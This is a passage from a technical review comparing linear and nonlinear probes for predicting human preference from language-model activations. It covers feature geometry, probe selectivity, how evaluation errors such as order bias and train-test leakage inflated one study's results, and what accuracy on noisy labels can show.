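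Researchers fitting a reward probe can't solve this problem by choosing a better feature, as interpretability researchers can, because the probe has to predict whatever people approve of.

Training data may determine which directions exist. Lee and colleagues report that a linear map from a subject to a related object, such as from a country to its capital, tends to emerge when the two often appear together in the training text. They did not find one for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. If the same holds for qualities of a reply, probes would work worst on qualities that are rare in pretraining text, but nobody seems to have tested this.

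Much of the literature assumes linearity without testing it. For example, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the weights of linear probes to study how moral concepts relate, which presupposes that each concept has a direction. Such results can't count as evidence that features are linear, and without a nonlinear probe for comparison, they can't show what a linear probe misses.

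### Circles and syntax

The days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the claim that all features are one-dimensional. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then grouped features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

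A linear probe can express some preferences over days arranged in a circle, but not others. If day k is at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), any weighted sum of the two coordinates has the form R·cos(2πk/7 − φ), which has one peak and one trough around the circle. A probe that points midway between Saturday and Sunday gives both days a score of 0.90 and every other day at most 0.22, so it can express a preference for weekends. No linear probe can score Monday, Wednesday and Friday above the other four days, because the score would have to dip on Tuesday and Thursday, which requires more than one peak. Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a two-dimensional subspace. It is nonlinear only in that no single direction captures it.

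More recent work suggests that the circle isn't a continuous scale. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle at constant speed in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's behaviour changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and shifting rapidly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day towards the previous one, and took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so time of day has its own direction,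 separate from the circle.

The same experiments bear on how models represent an uncertain evaluator's beliefs. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to one of the two days instead of settling midway between them. They also moved towards the centre of the circle, by 21–27% when the odds were even. The theory of fallible evaluators requires a probe to read the average of the two possibilities, which a probe on these activations would not do. Weekdays are only one example, however, and they are discrete.

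Grammar provides a different counterexample. A structural probe tries to recover the tree of grammatical relations in a sentence by applying a learned linear map to the words' activations. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaced this probe with a kernel version, which measures similarity with a radial basis function. It recovered the trees better in every language tested, without added parameters. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and again found that the radial basis function beat the linear probe on the language model BERT. Probes with the same number of parameters can differ in capacity, so some of the gain may come from the probe itself. Lee and Kondor note that even the standard structural probe amounts to a quadratic form after a linear change of basis, so it isn't a single direction.

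### Evaluative features

Weekdays and grammar have little to do with approval, and there is little evidence that evaluative features are encoded nonlinearly. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fitted probes that separate harmful from harmless requests on an aligned model, then applied them to fine-tuned versions of it. At the end of the request, a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer both kept all of their separation. At the last token of the chat template (the fixed text that follows the request), the linear probe kept 38% of its separation and the network kept 51% in the versions where fine-tuning had weakened refusal.

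The gap suggests that some of the signal lies outside the linear probe's original direction. But a linear probe refitted on each version kept 67%, more than the nonlinear probe kept without refitting, so a shift in the direction could explain much of the loss. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different sources, so a probe may have picked up their length or style rather than harmfulness.

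Sentiment is another ambiguous case. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) breaks linear probes down into features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Individual features predicted toxicity well at every layer but sentiment only weakly. The feature with the largest weight for sentiment was active on 87 of 100 prompts, almost equally for positive and negative reviews. The paper attributes the weak signal to an encoding that is spread over many features or has some geometric shape. An encoding spread over many features can still be a direction, since a weighted sum can combine any number of features. Earlier studies found directions for the sentiment of film reviews.

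### What a successful linear probe leaves open

A linear probe can succeed even if the feature plays almost no part in how the network organises its activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, define a stricter standard. Let z be a list of factors that generate the inputs, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. A network is a linear world model of z if its activations have the form

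h(x) = Wz(x) + μ + e(x)

where the residual e is uncorrelated with z and its variance is at most σ² times the variance that comes from z. When σ² is small, the factors account for most of what varies in the activations. A probe tests something weaker, namely whether a weighted sum of h recovers z.

For example, suppose h has two uncorrelated coordinates, truth with variance 1 and writing style with variance 99. A linear probe recovers truth perfectly, although truth makes up only 1% of the variance.

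Random networks show how little decodability can mean. If a network computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth target. In a simulation with two factors, Kutluozen and colleagues found that a linear probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. They propose three tests that such a network can fail:

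- Reverse predictivity: how much of the variance in the activations can a linear function of the factors explain?
- Spectral concentration: are the directions in which the activations vary most linear functions of the factors?
- Transfer: does a probe fitted under one condition work under another?

In the simulation, the factors explained about 20% of the variance in a wide untrained network. They explained 78% in a network trained to output the factors and 99% when training also penalised large weights, although a linear probe did equally well on both trained networks.

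The researchers then tested DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, on drawings of people and animals in two visual styles. Linear probes on the activations explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions. The positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. A probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.91 in the style it was trained on and 0.65 in the other. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds real structure, but that this structure falls well short of a linear world model. Probes were more accurate on larger versions of DINOv3, even though the factors being probed accounted for a smaller share of the variance in the activations.

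The tests can miss a feature that has a clean direction but little variance, and so far Kutluozen and colleagues have applied them only to vision models.

A reward probe needs only one accurate weighted sum, not a linear world model. However, a penalty on squared weights suppresses features with low variance unless there is plenty of data. If a feature varies a tenth as much, its weight has to be ten times larger to have the same effect on the reward, which makes the penalty 100 times larger. The drop in accuracy between styles is more worrying, because people use reward probes to score replies that differ from those in the training set.

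### What a successful nonlinear probe leaves open

If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The probe's success then shows little about what the network itself has computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this effect with the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

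| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that its greater capacity may explain the difference. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units makes the network much more selective and barely lowers its accuracy. A suitable penalty on the weights or a smaller training set can also improve selectivity, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably improve it.

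*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, explains that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features. A good control task has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will let it solve a task when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes beat their controls. A similar check for a reward probe would shuffle the labels among preference pairs with the same difference in length, and any remaining accuracy would come from length.

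Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts in place of a trained classifier. The method scored 74% on a control task, which made it the least selective in the comparison, though another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations that make it easy to identify the current word also make the control task easier. Hewitt and Liang had found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate but less selective than those on its second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

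### When nonlinear probes undo a correction

Nonlinear probes can also recover information that researchers believe they have removed. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied what networks that predict molecular properties encode about a molecule's shape. Steier first removed composition (the share of each element and the number of atoms) by fitting a linear regression of the activations on composition and subtracting its predictions. As a check, Steier then probed the residuals for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights, had an R² (the share of variance explained) of about −0.003, slightly worse than always guessing the mean. Boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear, reached 0.68 to 0.95 on the same residuals.

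For example, suppose a molecule has 0, 1 or 3 oxygen atoms with equal probability, and one activation equals the square of that number (0, 1 or 9). The best linear prediction of the activation from the number of oxygen atoms leaves residuals of 0.86, −1.29 and 0.43. These have zero correlation with the number of oxygen atoms, so a linear probe can't use them to predict that number. But the three residuals are different, so a decision tree can recover the number exactly.

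Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of analysis. The scores are a misleading measure of what the network encodes about shape, but the trees did predict the mass of molecules they hadn't trained on. Information about mass was still in the residuals because a linear correction removes only linear traces. Similarly, if a researcher tries to make a reward ignore length by subtracting its linear effect from the activations and fitting trees to the residuals, the trees could reconstruct length and still reward it.

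### Which nonlinear probes are principled

If linear probes miss some features and unrestricted ones can learn too much by themselves, a researcher needs a reason to choose something in between. Lee and Kondor's case for polynomials rests on the partly arbitrary coordinates of a representation. To see where the arbitrariness comes from, suppose two networks have final hidden states h and h* and output matrices U and U*, and give the same scores for every input:

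U*h*(x) = Uh(x)

If both matrices have full rank and the hidden states span the whole space, U* has a left inverse, and multiplying by it gives h*(x) = Mh(x) for a single invertible matrix M.

Requiring a family of probes to stay the same under such changes doesn't narrow the choice much, because even the set of all continuous functions meets this requirement. Lee and Kondor arrive at polynomials by also requiring the family to be shallow, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of a finite list of functions.

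The theorem's result depends largely on how it defines shallowness. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units also keeps its form under a change of coordinates, since the new weights absorb the change. The theorem excludes it because the sum of two such networks can need 512 units. The sum of two low-rank quadratics with 8 terms each can likewise need 16, yet Lee and Kondor favour low-rank quadratics as a structured part of the quadratic family. If the criterion is stability under changes of coordinates, small networks are as well founded as low-rank quadratics. The symmetry is also exact only at the final layer, while linear probes tend to work best at middle layers.

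A quadratic probe can't fit every curved feature, because some require a higher degree. Lee and Kondor tested this by placing 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. Polynomials of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, and polynomials of degree N reached at least 98.5% accuracy for every N from 2 to 8. Similarly, a preference for Monday, Wednesday and Friday needs degree 3, because it switches between liked and disliked six times around the week and a quadratic can switch only four times.

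Lee and Kondor probed language models for whether a subject and verb agree in number, which depends on a product because both must be singular or both plural. They ran 30 linear probes on each word and fed the 60 scores into a final function. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Across three Pythia model sizes, a linear final function reached 0.73 to 0.76, while a quadratic with a single product term reached 0.90 to 0.96, a gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points. A full quadratic reached only 0.82 to 0.87 because it fitted the training data almost perfectly and generalised worse.

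They also tried a target closer to human approval, namely whether a model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The linear function reached 0.906, and the quadratic function with one product reached 0.976. These results show that a product helps when the label is a product by definition, but not how often people's judgements have this form.

### A model's own preferences

A linear probe can predict evaluative choices very well if they are the model's own. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B each choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing on 6,000 tasks that ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. From these choices, the researchers estimated a utility score for each task. They then used ridge regression to predict the scores from the activations at the token that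 ends the user's turn. They fitted the regression on 4,000 tasks, chose the penalty on another 1,000 and tested on the rest.

The linear probes' predicted utilities had a correlation with the actual utilities of 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. On topics missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. Both probes beat a linear probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder, so the activations contain more information about the model's choices than a description of the task does. Because that baseline is also linear, the comparison doesn't show whether a nonlinear probe would have done better.

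In Gemma, the direction also controls the model's choices. Adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other moved the chance of the model picking the first task to about 1% or about 99%, depending on the sign. The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues don't claim that the direction is unique, and several orthogonal probes predicted choices on similar tasks.

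These are preferences about what the model would rather do, which can differ from what it expects people to like. A model might avoid a tedious task even while representing that the user wants it done. In the persona experiments, the Gemma probe scored harmful exchanges 4.52 points below benign ones by default, but 1.15 points above them when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. People's views of harmful replies hadn't changed, so a reward based on this direction would favour harm whenever the model adopted such a character. The probe on the text encoder didn't show this reversal.

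Training on human feedback may bring a model's preferences closer to people's, but Gilg and colleagues measured only the model's choices. A probe for human preferences needs human labels, and it predicts how good a reply is rather than how appealing a task is. Their study is still relevant because it gives evidence that one weighted sum of activations can summarise a consistent evaluator's choices across many topics.

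### Prediction and representation

The more a probe can compute on its own, the less its success shows about what the network represents. A researcher who claims that a model represents harmfulness should therefore prefer a simple probe, run control tasks and check that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

A reward probe, by contrast, is meant to predict how people will judge new replies. If its hidden layer multiplies truth by confidence, and the network hasn't already done so, the reward improves. The relevant test is accuracy on new human judgements, where a probe that has only memorised its training labels will do badly. Low selectivity is still a warning, since a probe that can memorise random labels can also memorise raters' mistakes.

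Accuracy on held-out data doesn't reveal a bias shared by the training and test labels, such as favoring longer replies. Linear probes learn such a bias as easily as nonlinear ones.

These doubts apply fully when a reward probe relies on a claim about representation. Lang and Forré's proposal, for example, works only if directions keep their meaning from one representation to another. Predicting the evaluator's ratings accurately can't establish this, because the ratings cover only one of the two representations.

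## Controlled comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes

The most direct way to test whether a reward probe needs to be nonlinear is to fit linear and nonlinear probes to the same activations and human choices, then compare how often each picks the preferred reply in new pairs. Kirin's study comes closest to this, using the HH-RLHF conversations and the language model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. A linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of held-out pairs, and a small neural network that scores each reply separately picked it in 64.9%. When both used the same 512 numbers as input, the network's lead was 2.3 percentage points.

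### The gap on identical activations

Ouro passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin took the hidden state after the last pass and averaged it over the final 384 tokens of the conversation, which gives 2,048 numbers per reply. The probes were trained on 32,000 pairs, and the table shows their results on another 8,000.

| Method | Input | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
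| Pick the longer reply | Length | 51.8% | 50.8 to 53.0 |
| Linear probe | 2,048 activations | 61.5% | 60.5 to 62.6 |
| Linear probe | 512 components | 62.5% | not given |
| Network scoring each reply | 512 components | 64.9% | 63.8 to 65.9 |
| Network reading both replies | 512 components per reply | 65.6% | 64.5 to 66.6 |

The 512 components are the directions in which the activations vary most. Compressing the input this way raised the linear probe's accuracy by about a point, so nonlinearity doesn't explain the whole difference between 61.5% and 64.9%. A linear probe on 512 components has a quarter as many weights to estimate as one on the full activations, and when labels are noisy, having fewer weights can help accuracy more than the lost information hurts it.

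The remaining gap of 2.3 points has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.1, so it is unlikely to be chance. We can also use the width of the interval to estimate roughly how often the probes disagree. If they give different answers on a share m of n pairs, the standard error of the gap is about √(m/n), so an interval of ±0.8 points on 8,000 pairs implies that m is roughly 13%. The network alone is right on about 8% of pairs, and the linear probe alone is right on about 5.5%.

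Kirin tuned the network's width and penalty on a validation set, and the network's score is the average of five copies with different random starts. The linear probes in the main comparison each used one fixed penalty. Some of the 2.3 points could therefore come from tuning and averaging. But the best setting found had the smallest width and the strongest penalty in the search range, so a setting outside that range might have done better still.

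The network that reads both replies tests whether choices depend on a comparison that separate scores can't express. Its lead over the per-reply network is 0.7 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.4. Before fitting the networks, Kirin decided to count a lead as real only if its whole interval lay above zero, and as no more than one point only if the whole interval lay below one. This interval meets neither condition, so the result is unresolved. Two secondary comparisons, one using all four passes and one using a version of Ouro with further reinforcement learning, gave leads of −0.3 and 0.0 points, with both intervals below one. If people's choices were often cyclic in a way these networks could detect, reading both replies should have helped more.

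Length explains little of the probes' success. A logistic regression on the differences in length and the size of the activation vectors reached 52.9%, 8.6 points below the linear probe.

These results come from one dataset and one family of models with 2.6 billion parameters. The linear probe reached 61.9% on the version with further reinforcement learning, so that extra training hardly mattered. Ouro is also unusual because it reuses its layers, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a standard language model.

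### How missing controls produced 95%

The first version of Kirin's paper reported two results that did not hold after corrections: 95.2% for a larger nonlinear readout, called the evaluator, and 84.5% for a linear probe. These results would have suggested that preference is easy to read from activations and that the nonlinear readout is better by more than ten points.

The 95.2% accuracy came from a bias towards whichever reply appeared first. The evaluator takes two replies in order and gives a positive score if it favours the first. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Repeating that test gave 94.9%. With the preferred reply second, accuracy fell to 19.2%, because the evaluator favoured the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs.

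Write s(c, r) for the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) for the score with the rejected reply first. Two averages separate the effect of content from the effect of order:

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

The order part averaged +1.26, so the original test could count a pair as correct even when its content part was negative, meaning the evaluator had judged the replies wrongly. For example, a content part of −0.5 gives a score of −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76 with the chosen reply first. If a pair counts as correct only when its content part is positive, accuracy is 64.7%.

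Kirin had checked for an order effect by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which showed that the evaluator responded to content. But the correlation could not reveal a constant order effect, because adding 1.26 to every score leaves it unchanged.

The bias also made accuracy appear to collapse during training. The first version reported that accuracy peaked at 95.2% after two passes through the data and fell to 62.4% by the fifth, but it was the preference for the first reply that rose and fell. When only the content part is counted, accuracy rises from 63.7% to 65.3% and never collapses.

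The linear probe's 84.5% accuracy came from leakage between training and test data. Each pair supplied two examples, the difference h_A − h_B and its negative, and Kirin split the examples at random without keeping the two together. A linear probe without an intercept that classifies one correctly must also classify the other correctly, so the training labels determined the answers to many test examples. With 2,048 weights and only 1,000 examples in the dataset, the probe could fit the training labels even if they followed no pattern. With both examples from each pair on the same side of the split, the probe's accuracy on the larger dataset is 61.5%.

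The same kind of leakage lowered the accuracy of a probe on single replies to 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set with the opposite label. Because the two replies share a conversation, the probe matched them and gave the test reply its partner's label. With a proper split, the probe labels 54.9% of single replies correctly.

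The second version fixed both problems but introduced the truncation error described in the first section. After truncation, 649 of the 8,000 held-out pairs consisted of two identical inputs, including 34 pairs whose texts were already identical. Identical inputs have a score difference of zero, which Kirin's rule counted as an error. This alone lowered the probe's accuracy on all four passes from 60.6% to 56.5%.

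A reader of any study that compares reward probes on preference pairs should therefore ask for three checks:

- If a readout takes both replies at once, did the researchers score every pair in both orders and average the results?
- Did they split the data by pair, and is the number of pairs with examples on both sides of the split zero?
- How many pairs became identical after truncation, and did ties count as half correct?

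The errors can distort comparisons between linear and nonlinear probes. A probe that scores each reply separately can't favour the first one, so order bias inflates only the accuracy of readouts that take both replies. Leakage tends to help whichever probe memorises best, which is usually the nonlinear one. Neither probe can be right on an identical pair, so counting ties as errors lowers both probes' accuracy by the same proportion and shrinks any gap between them.

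### Head comparisons on trained backbones

Several other studies compare linear and nonlinear heads while also training the backbone. In 2024, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović tested three heads on a model with 551 million parameters. Each head computes the reward as f(h)·w, where h is the last token's final hidden state and w is a learned vector. In the linear head, f leaves h unchanged, and the head has 1,536 learned weights. In the second, f is a learned linear map followed by the S-shaped tanh function, and the head has 2.4 million weights. In the third, which has 19 million weights, f is a SwiGLU network. It multiplies two learned functions of h, so it can represent products of features fairly directly.

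The researchers trained each head with a contrastive loss, which is close to the Bradley–Terry loss, and a separable loss, which pushes the scores of preferred responses above zero and those of rejected responses below zero. The results below are for GLUE (a collection of language tasks), GPT4All (a suite of commonsense questions), and RACE (a reading comprehension test).

| Loss | Head | GLUE | GPT4All | RACE |
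|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Linear | 75.1 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Separable | tanh | 75.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Separable | SwiGLU | 75.2 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| Contrastive | Linear | 75.0 | 57.7 | 54.1 |
| Contrastive | tanh | 73.9 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Contrastive | SwiGLU | 74.0 | 58.3 | 56.0 |

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović write that SwiGLU does best on all three benchmarks with either loss, but with the contrastive loss the linear head scores a point higher on GLUE. SwiGLU's largest gain over the linear head is 1.9 points, while changing the loss moves the linear head's RACE score by 2.4 points, so the choice of head mattered no more than the choice of loss. The benchmarks have correct answers, and many of the training pairs match a correct answer with an incorrect one, so we can learn little from the results about how people weigh one quality of a reply against another.

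Two studies of reward models for images and text compared more heads. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 73,000 examples, updating a small set of weights added to the backbone. Averaged over six benchmarks, a linear head scored 64.0%, and nonlinear heads ranged from 60.5% with tanh to 64.8% with SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The best nonlinear head therefore beat the linear one by less than a point, much less than the gap of over four points between the best and worst activation functions.

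*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger advantage for SiLU, using a seven-billion-parameter model and about 200,000 preference pairs.

| Head | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| Two linear layers | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Two layers with tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| Two layers with SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| Three layers with SiLU | 71.4% | 90.6% |
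| Four layers with SiLU | 69.1% | 88.2% |
| Five layers with SiLU | 73.5% | 88.8% |

Two linear layers with nothing between them still compute a weighted sum, because W₂(W₁h) = (W₂W₁)h. The first two heads can therefore express the same rewards, so the 2.9-point difference between their scores on the second benchmark must come from how training went. That difference is as large as the further gain from adding SiLU. Adding a third and fourth layer lowers the score on the first benchmark to 71.4% and 69.1%, but a fifth raises it to 73.5%. This pattern is also hard to explain by what the heads can express.

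Zhang and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear head significantly improves a reward model. Their 5.3-point gain on VL-RewardBench is some evidence for this, but without repeated runs or intervals, it is hard to know how much of it would recur. For comparison, if two heads disagreed as often as Kirin's probes did, the interval on a benchmark of 1,000 pairs would be about ±2.3 points.

A backbone trained together with the reward head can learn the nonlinearity itself. If an extra layer in the head still helps, it probably does so by making training easier, for instance by letting the head adapt with less change to the backbone. Such gains are therefore not evidence about probes on frozen backbones.

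### Frozen backbones with other targets or without a linear baseline

A comparison on unmodified activations found no clear benefit from nonlinearity, although the target was not human preference. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts the reward that a language model can expect during reinforcement learning from its hidden states on the prompt and on its own reasoning. A linear probe had an average error of 0.124 and a correlation of 0.834 with the true values. Seven networks of one to nine layers had errors from 0.117 to 0.154 and correlations from 0.754 to 0.814. The lowest network error was therefore slightly smaller than the linear probe's, but every network had a lower correlation. The paper uses the linear probe, which also takes much less computation to refit as the language model changes during training.

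Expected reward may be an easier target for a linear probe than approval. A model solving a problem may already represent its chance of success, but it is less likely to represent how a stranger would weigh tone against accuracy. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) also found a strong linear signal for success. It averaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states over each attempt at a mathematics problem, compressed them to 50 dimensions and fitted a linear classifier. The classifier distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with about 80% accuracy at every layer. This result motivated the paper's linear reward model, but the experiment did not include a nonlinear classifier for comparison.

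Studies of preference on frozen activations often have the opposite gap, with nonlinear probes but no linear one. The largest is the set of more than 12,000 runs in which Sun and colleagues examined the Bradley–Terry model, the same paper that contains the error bound for neural networks. They took responses from six language models, computed embeddings with Gemma-2B and trained three kinds of reward model:

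- a neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss
- a neural network that classifies each response separately as a winner or a loser
- boosted decision trees that do the same classification

All three reward models, the Bradley–Terry network and the two classifiers, are nonlinear. The runs varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38%. For each test prompt, the reward model picked one of 500 responses, and a separate, stronger reward model scored the choice. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry network, which beat them only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. These results help in choosing a loss but don't show whether a linear probe would have done as well.

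The paper says the Bradley–Terry loss requires a neural network because both responses must pass through the same function. That requirement rules out ordinary decision-tree software but not linear probes, which the paper mentions in its account of work from 1973. Since all the runs took about 6,000 hours of processor time in total on stored embeddings, a linear probe would have added very little computation.

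The later experiments on reusing embeddings compared nonlinear probes with fine-tuned reward models, again using simulated labels. With few or very noisy labels, the probes on fixed embeddings matched or outperformed the fine-tuned models. They also generally performed about as well on prompts about harmlessness, but on prompts about helpfulness a fine-tuned Gemma-2B outperformed them as labels became more numerous and less noisy. On the helpfulness data, the frozen embedding may therefore have limited performance more than the form of the probe did.

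Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović found a similar limit when they froze the backbone. They trained only the head and its nonlinear layer on Qwen1.5 models, then compared the head's choices with those based on the models' own answer probabilities. On the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the head raised the GLUE score from 47.0 to 59.2 but lowered the RACE score from 68.1 to 46.6. They suggest that the frozen hidden states lack features for judging long passages. Another possible explanation is that the head uses only the last token, while the answer probabilities draw on every token of the answer.

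In *OR ELSE*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) give further evidence that a nonlinear probe is not necessarily accurate. They trained a network with about a million weights on frozen activations of Llama-3.2-1B, using 8,000 HH-RLHF pairs. It ranked only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly, below the 61.5% that Kirin's linear probe achieved on new pairs. A network that size could fit 8,000 labels far more closely, so three passes through the data may have been too few. Rane and colleagues also limited each conversation to 512 tokens. If that cut off the end of long conversations, some pairs would have become identical, as they did for Kirin.

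The next table collects the comparisons that include both kinds of head. Only the first two rows concern human preference on a frozen backbone.

| Study | Backbone | Data | Training examples | Linear | Nonlinear | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin, same 512 components | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, frozen | HH-RLHF | 32,000 pairs | 62.5% | 64.9% | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Kirin, linear probe on all activations | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, frozen | HH-RLHF | 32,000 pairs | 61.5% | 64.9% | 2.3 to 4.4 |
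| *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* | Qwen3-4B, hidden states | Expected reward | not given | r = 0.834 | r = 0.754 to 0.814 | not given |
| Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, separable loss | 551M model, trained | RACE | up to 492,000 pairs, mixed tasks | 56.5% | 56.6% to 57.6% | not given |
| *You Only Judge Once* | Molmo2-4B, partly trained | Six image-and-text benchmarks | 73,000 | 64.0% | 60.5% to 64.8% | not given |
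| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | about 200,000 pairs | 71.2% | 69.1% to 76.5% | not given |

### Data, backbone size, layer and pooling

Statistical theory predicts that the gap grows with the amount of data, because a linear probe reaches its best accuracy sooner. No published study seems to test this by training both kinds of probe on human preferences at several sample sizes. Comparing the studies in the table can't test it either, because they differ in almost everything, not just sample size. In Kirin's results at 32,000 pairs, the search selected the smallest and most heavily penalised network, and the linear probe improved when it had fewer weights. Both findings suggest that a shortage of data still limited the probes, so larger networks might gain from more pairs.

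The gap between linear and nonlinear probes may shrink as backbones grow, because a larger model may compute more combinations of features, such as "confident and true", which a linear probe can then read directly. The evidence is too thin to confirm this. The best nonlinear head led by 0.8 points on a four-billion-parameter backbone and by 5.3 on a seven-billion-parameter one, but the models and data differ, and training the backbone complicates both results. The product term in Lee and Kondor's grammar experiments helped by similar amounts at all three model sizes, so a gap can persist as models grow, at least for a label that is a product by definition.

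The choice of layer also matters, but existing comparisons mostly vary it for one kind of head at a time. Giving Kirin's linear probe the activations from all four passes instead of just the last lowered its accuracy from 61.5% to 60.6%, although the difference could be chance. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which builds reward models from image generators, found that accuracy rose steadily as the head received activations from 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers. The extra layers may have helped because its heads select among tokens instead of giving every activation a fixed weight. Three designs for its head all worked reasonably well. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that the depth of a linear probe on a frozen vision-language model helps determine which signals it picks up.

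Pooling can hide a need for nonlinearity. Kirin's network applies its nonlinear function after averaging over tokens, which may be too late. Return to the example in which a confident truth is worth 2, a hesitant truth 1, a hesitant falsehood 0 and a confident falsehood −2. Consider two replies of two equally long sentences each:

- The first reply has a confident truth and a hesitant falsehood, with an average value of 1.
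- The second has a hesitant truth and a confident falsehood, with an average value of −0.5.

Both replies are half true and half confident. If the activations encode only truth and confidence, averaging over tokens gives the same vector for both replies, and no probe applied to that average can tell them apart, however flexible it is. A nonlinear probe could tell them apart if it scored each token before averaging, and so could a linear probe if the backbone already had a direction for "confident and true".

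Kirin's evaluator, which learns how to pool tokens, scores 64.7%, close to the 64.9% from the network on averaged activations. But Kirin tested the two on different pairs, with different limits on text length, so this doesn't show that learned pooling is useless. In *You Only Judge Once*, reading the last token gave 64.8% and averaging gave 64.6%, but the backbone could adapt to either method. A test on a frozen backbone would need to try both linear and nonlinear scoring with each of several pooling methods.

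### What accuracy on noisy labels can show

An accuracy of 61.5% sounds poor, but part of the shortfall belongs to the labels. Suppose a label names the truly better reply with probability q, a probe picks the better reply with probability a, and their errors are independent. The probe agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)a

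If a fraction q of the labels are correct, a perfect probe would have a measured accuracy of q, and the measured gap between any two probes would be their true gap multiplied by 2q − 1. Nobody knows q for HH-RLHF, and Kirin doesn't report an accuracy ceiling.

| Correct labels | Linear probe's true accuracy | Network's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% |
| 67.5% | 86% | 93% |

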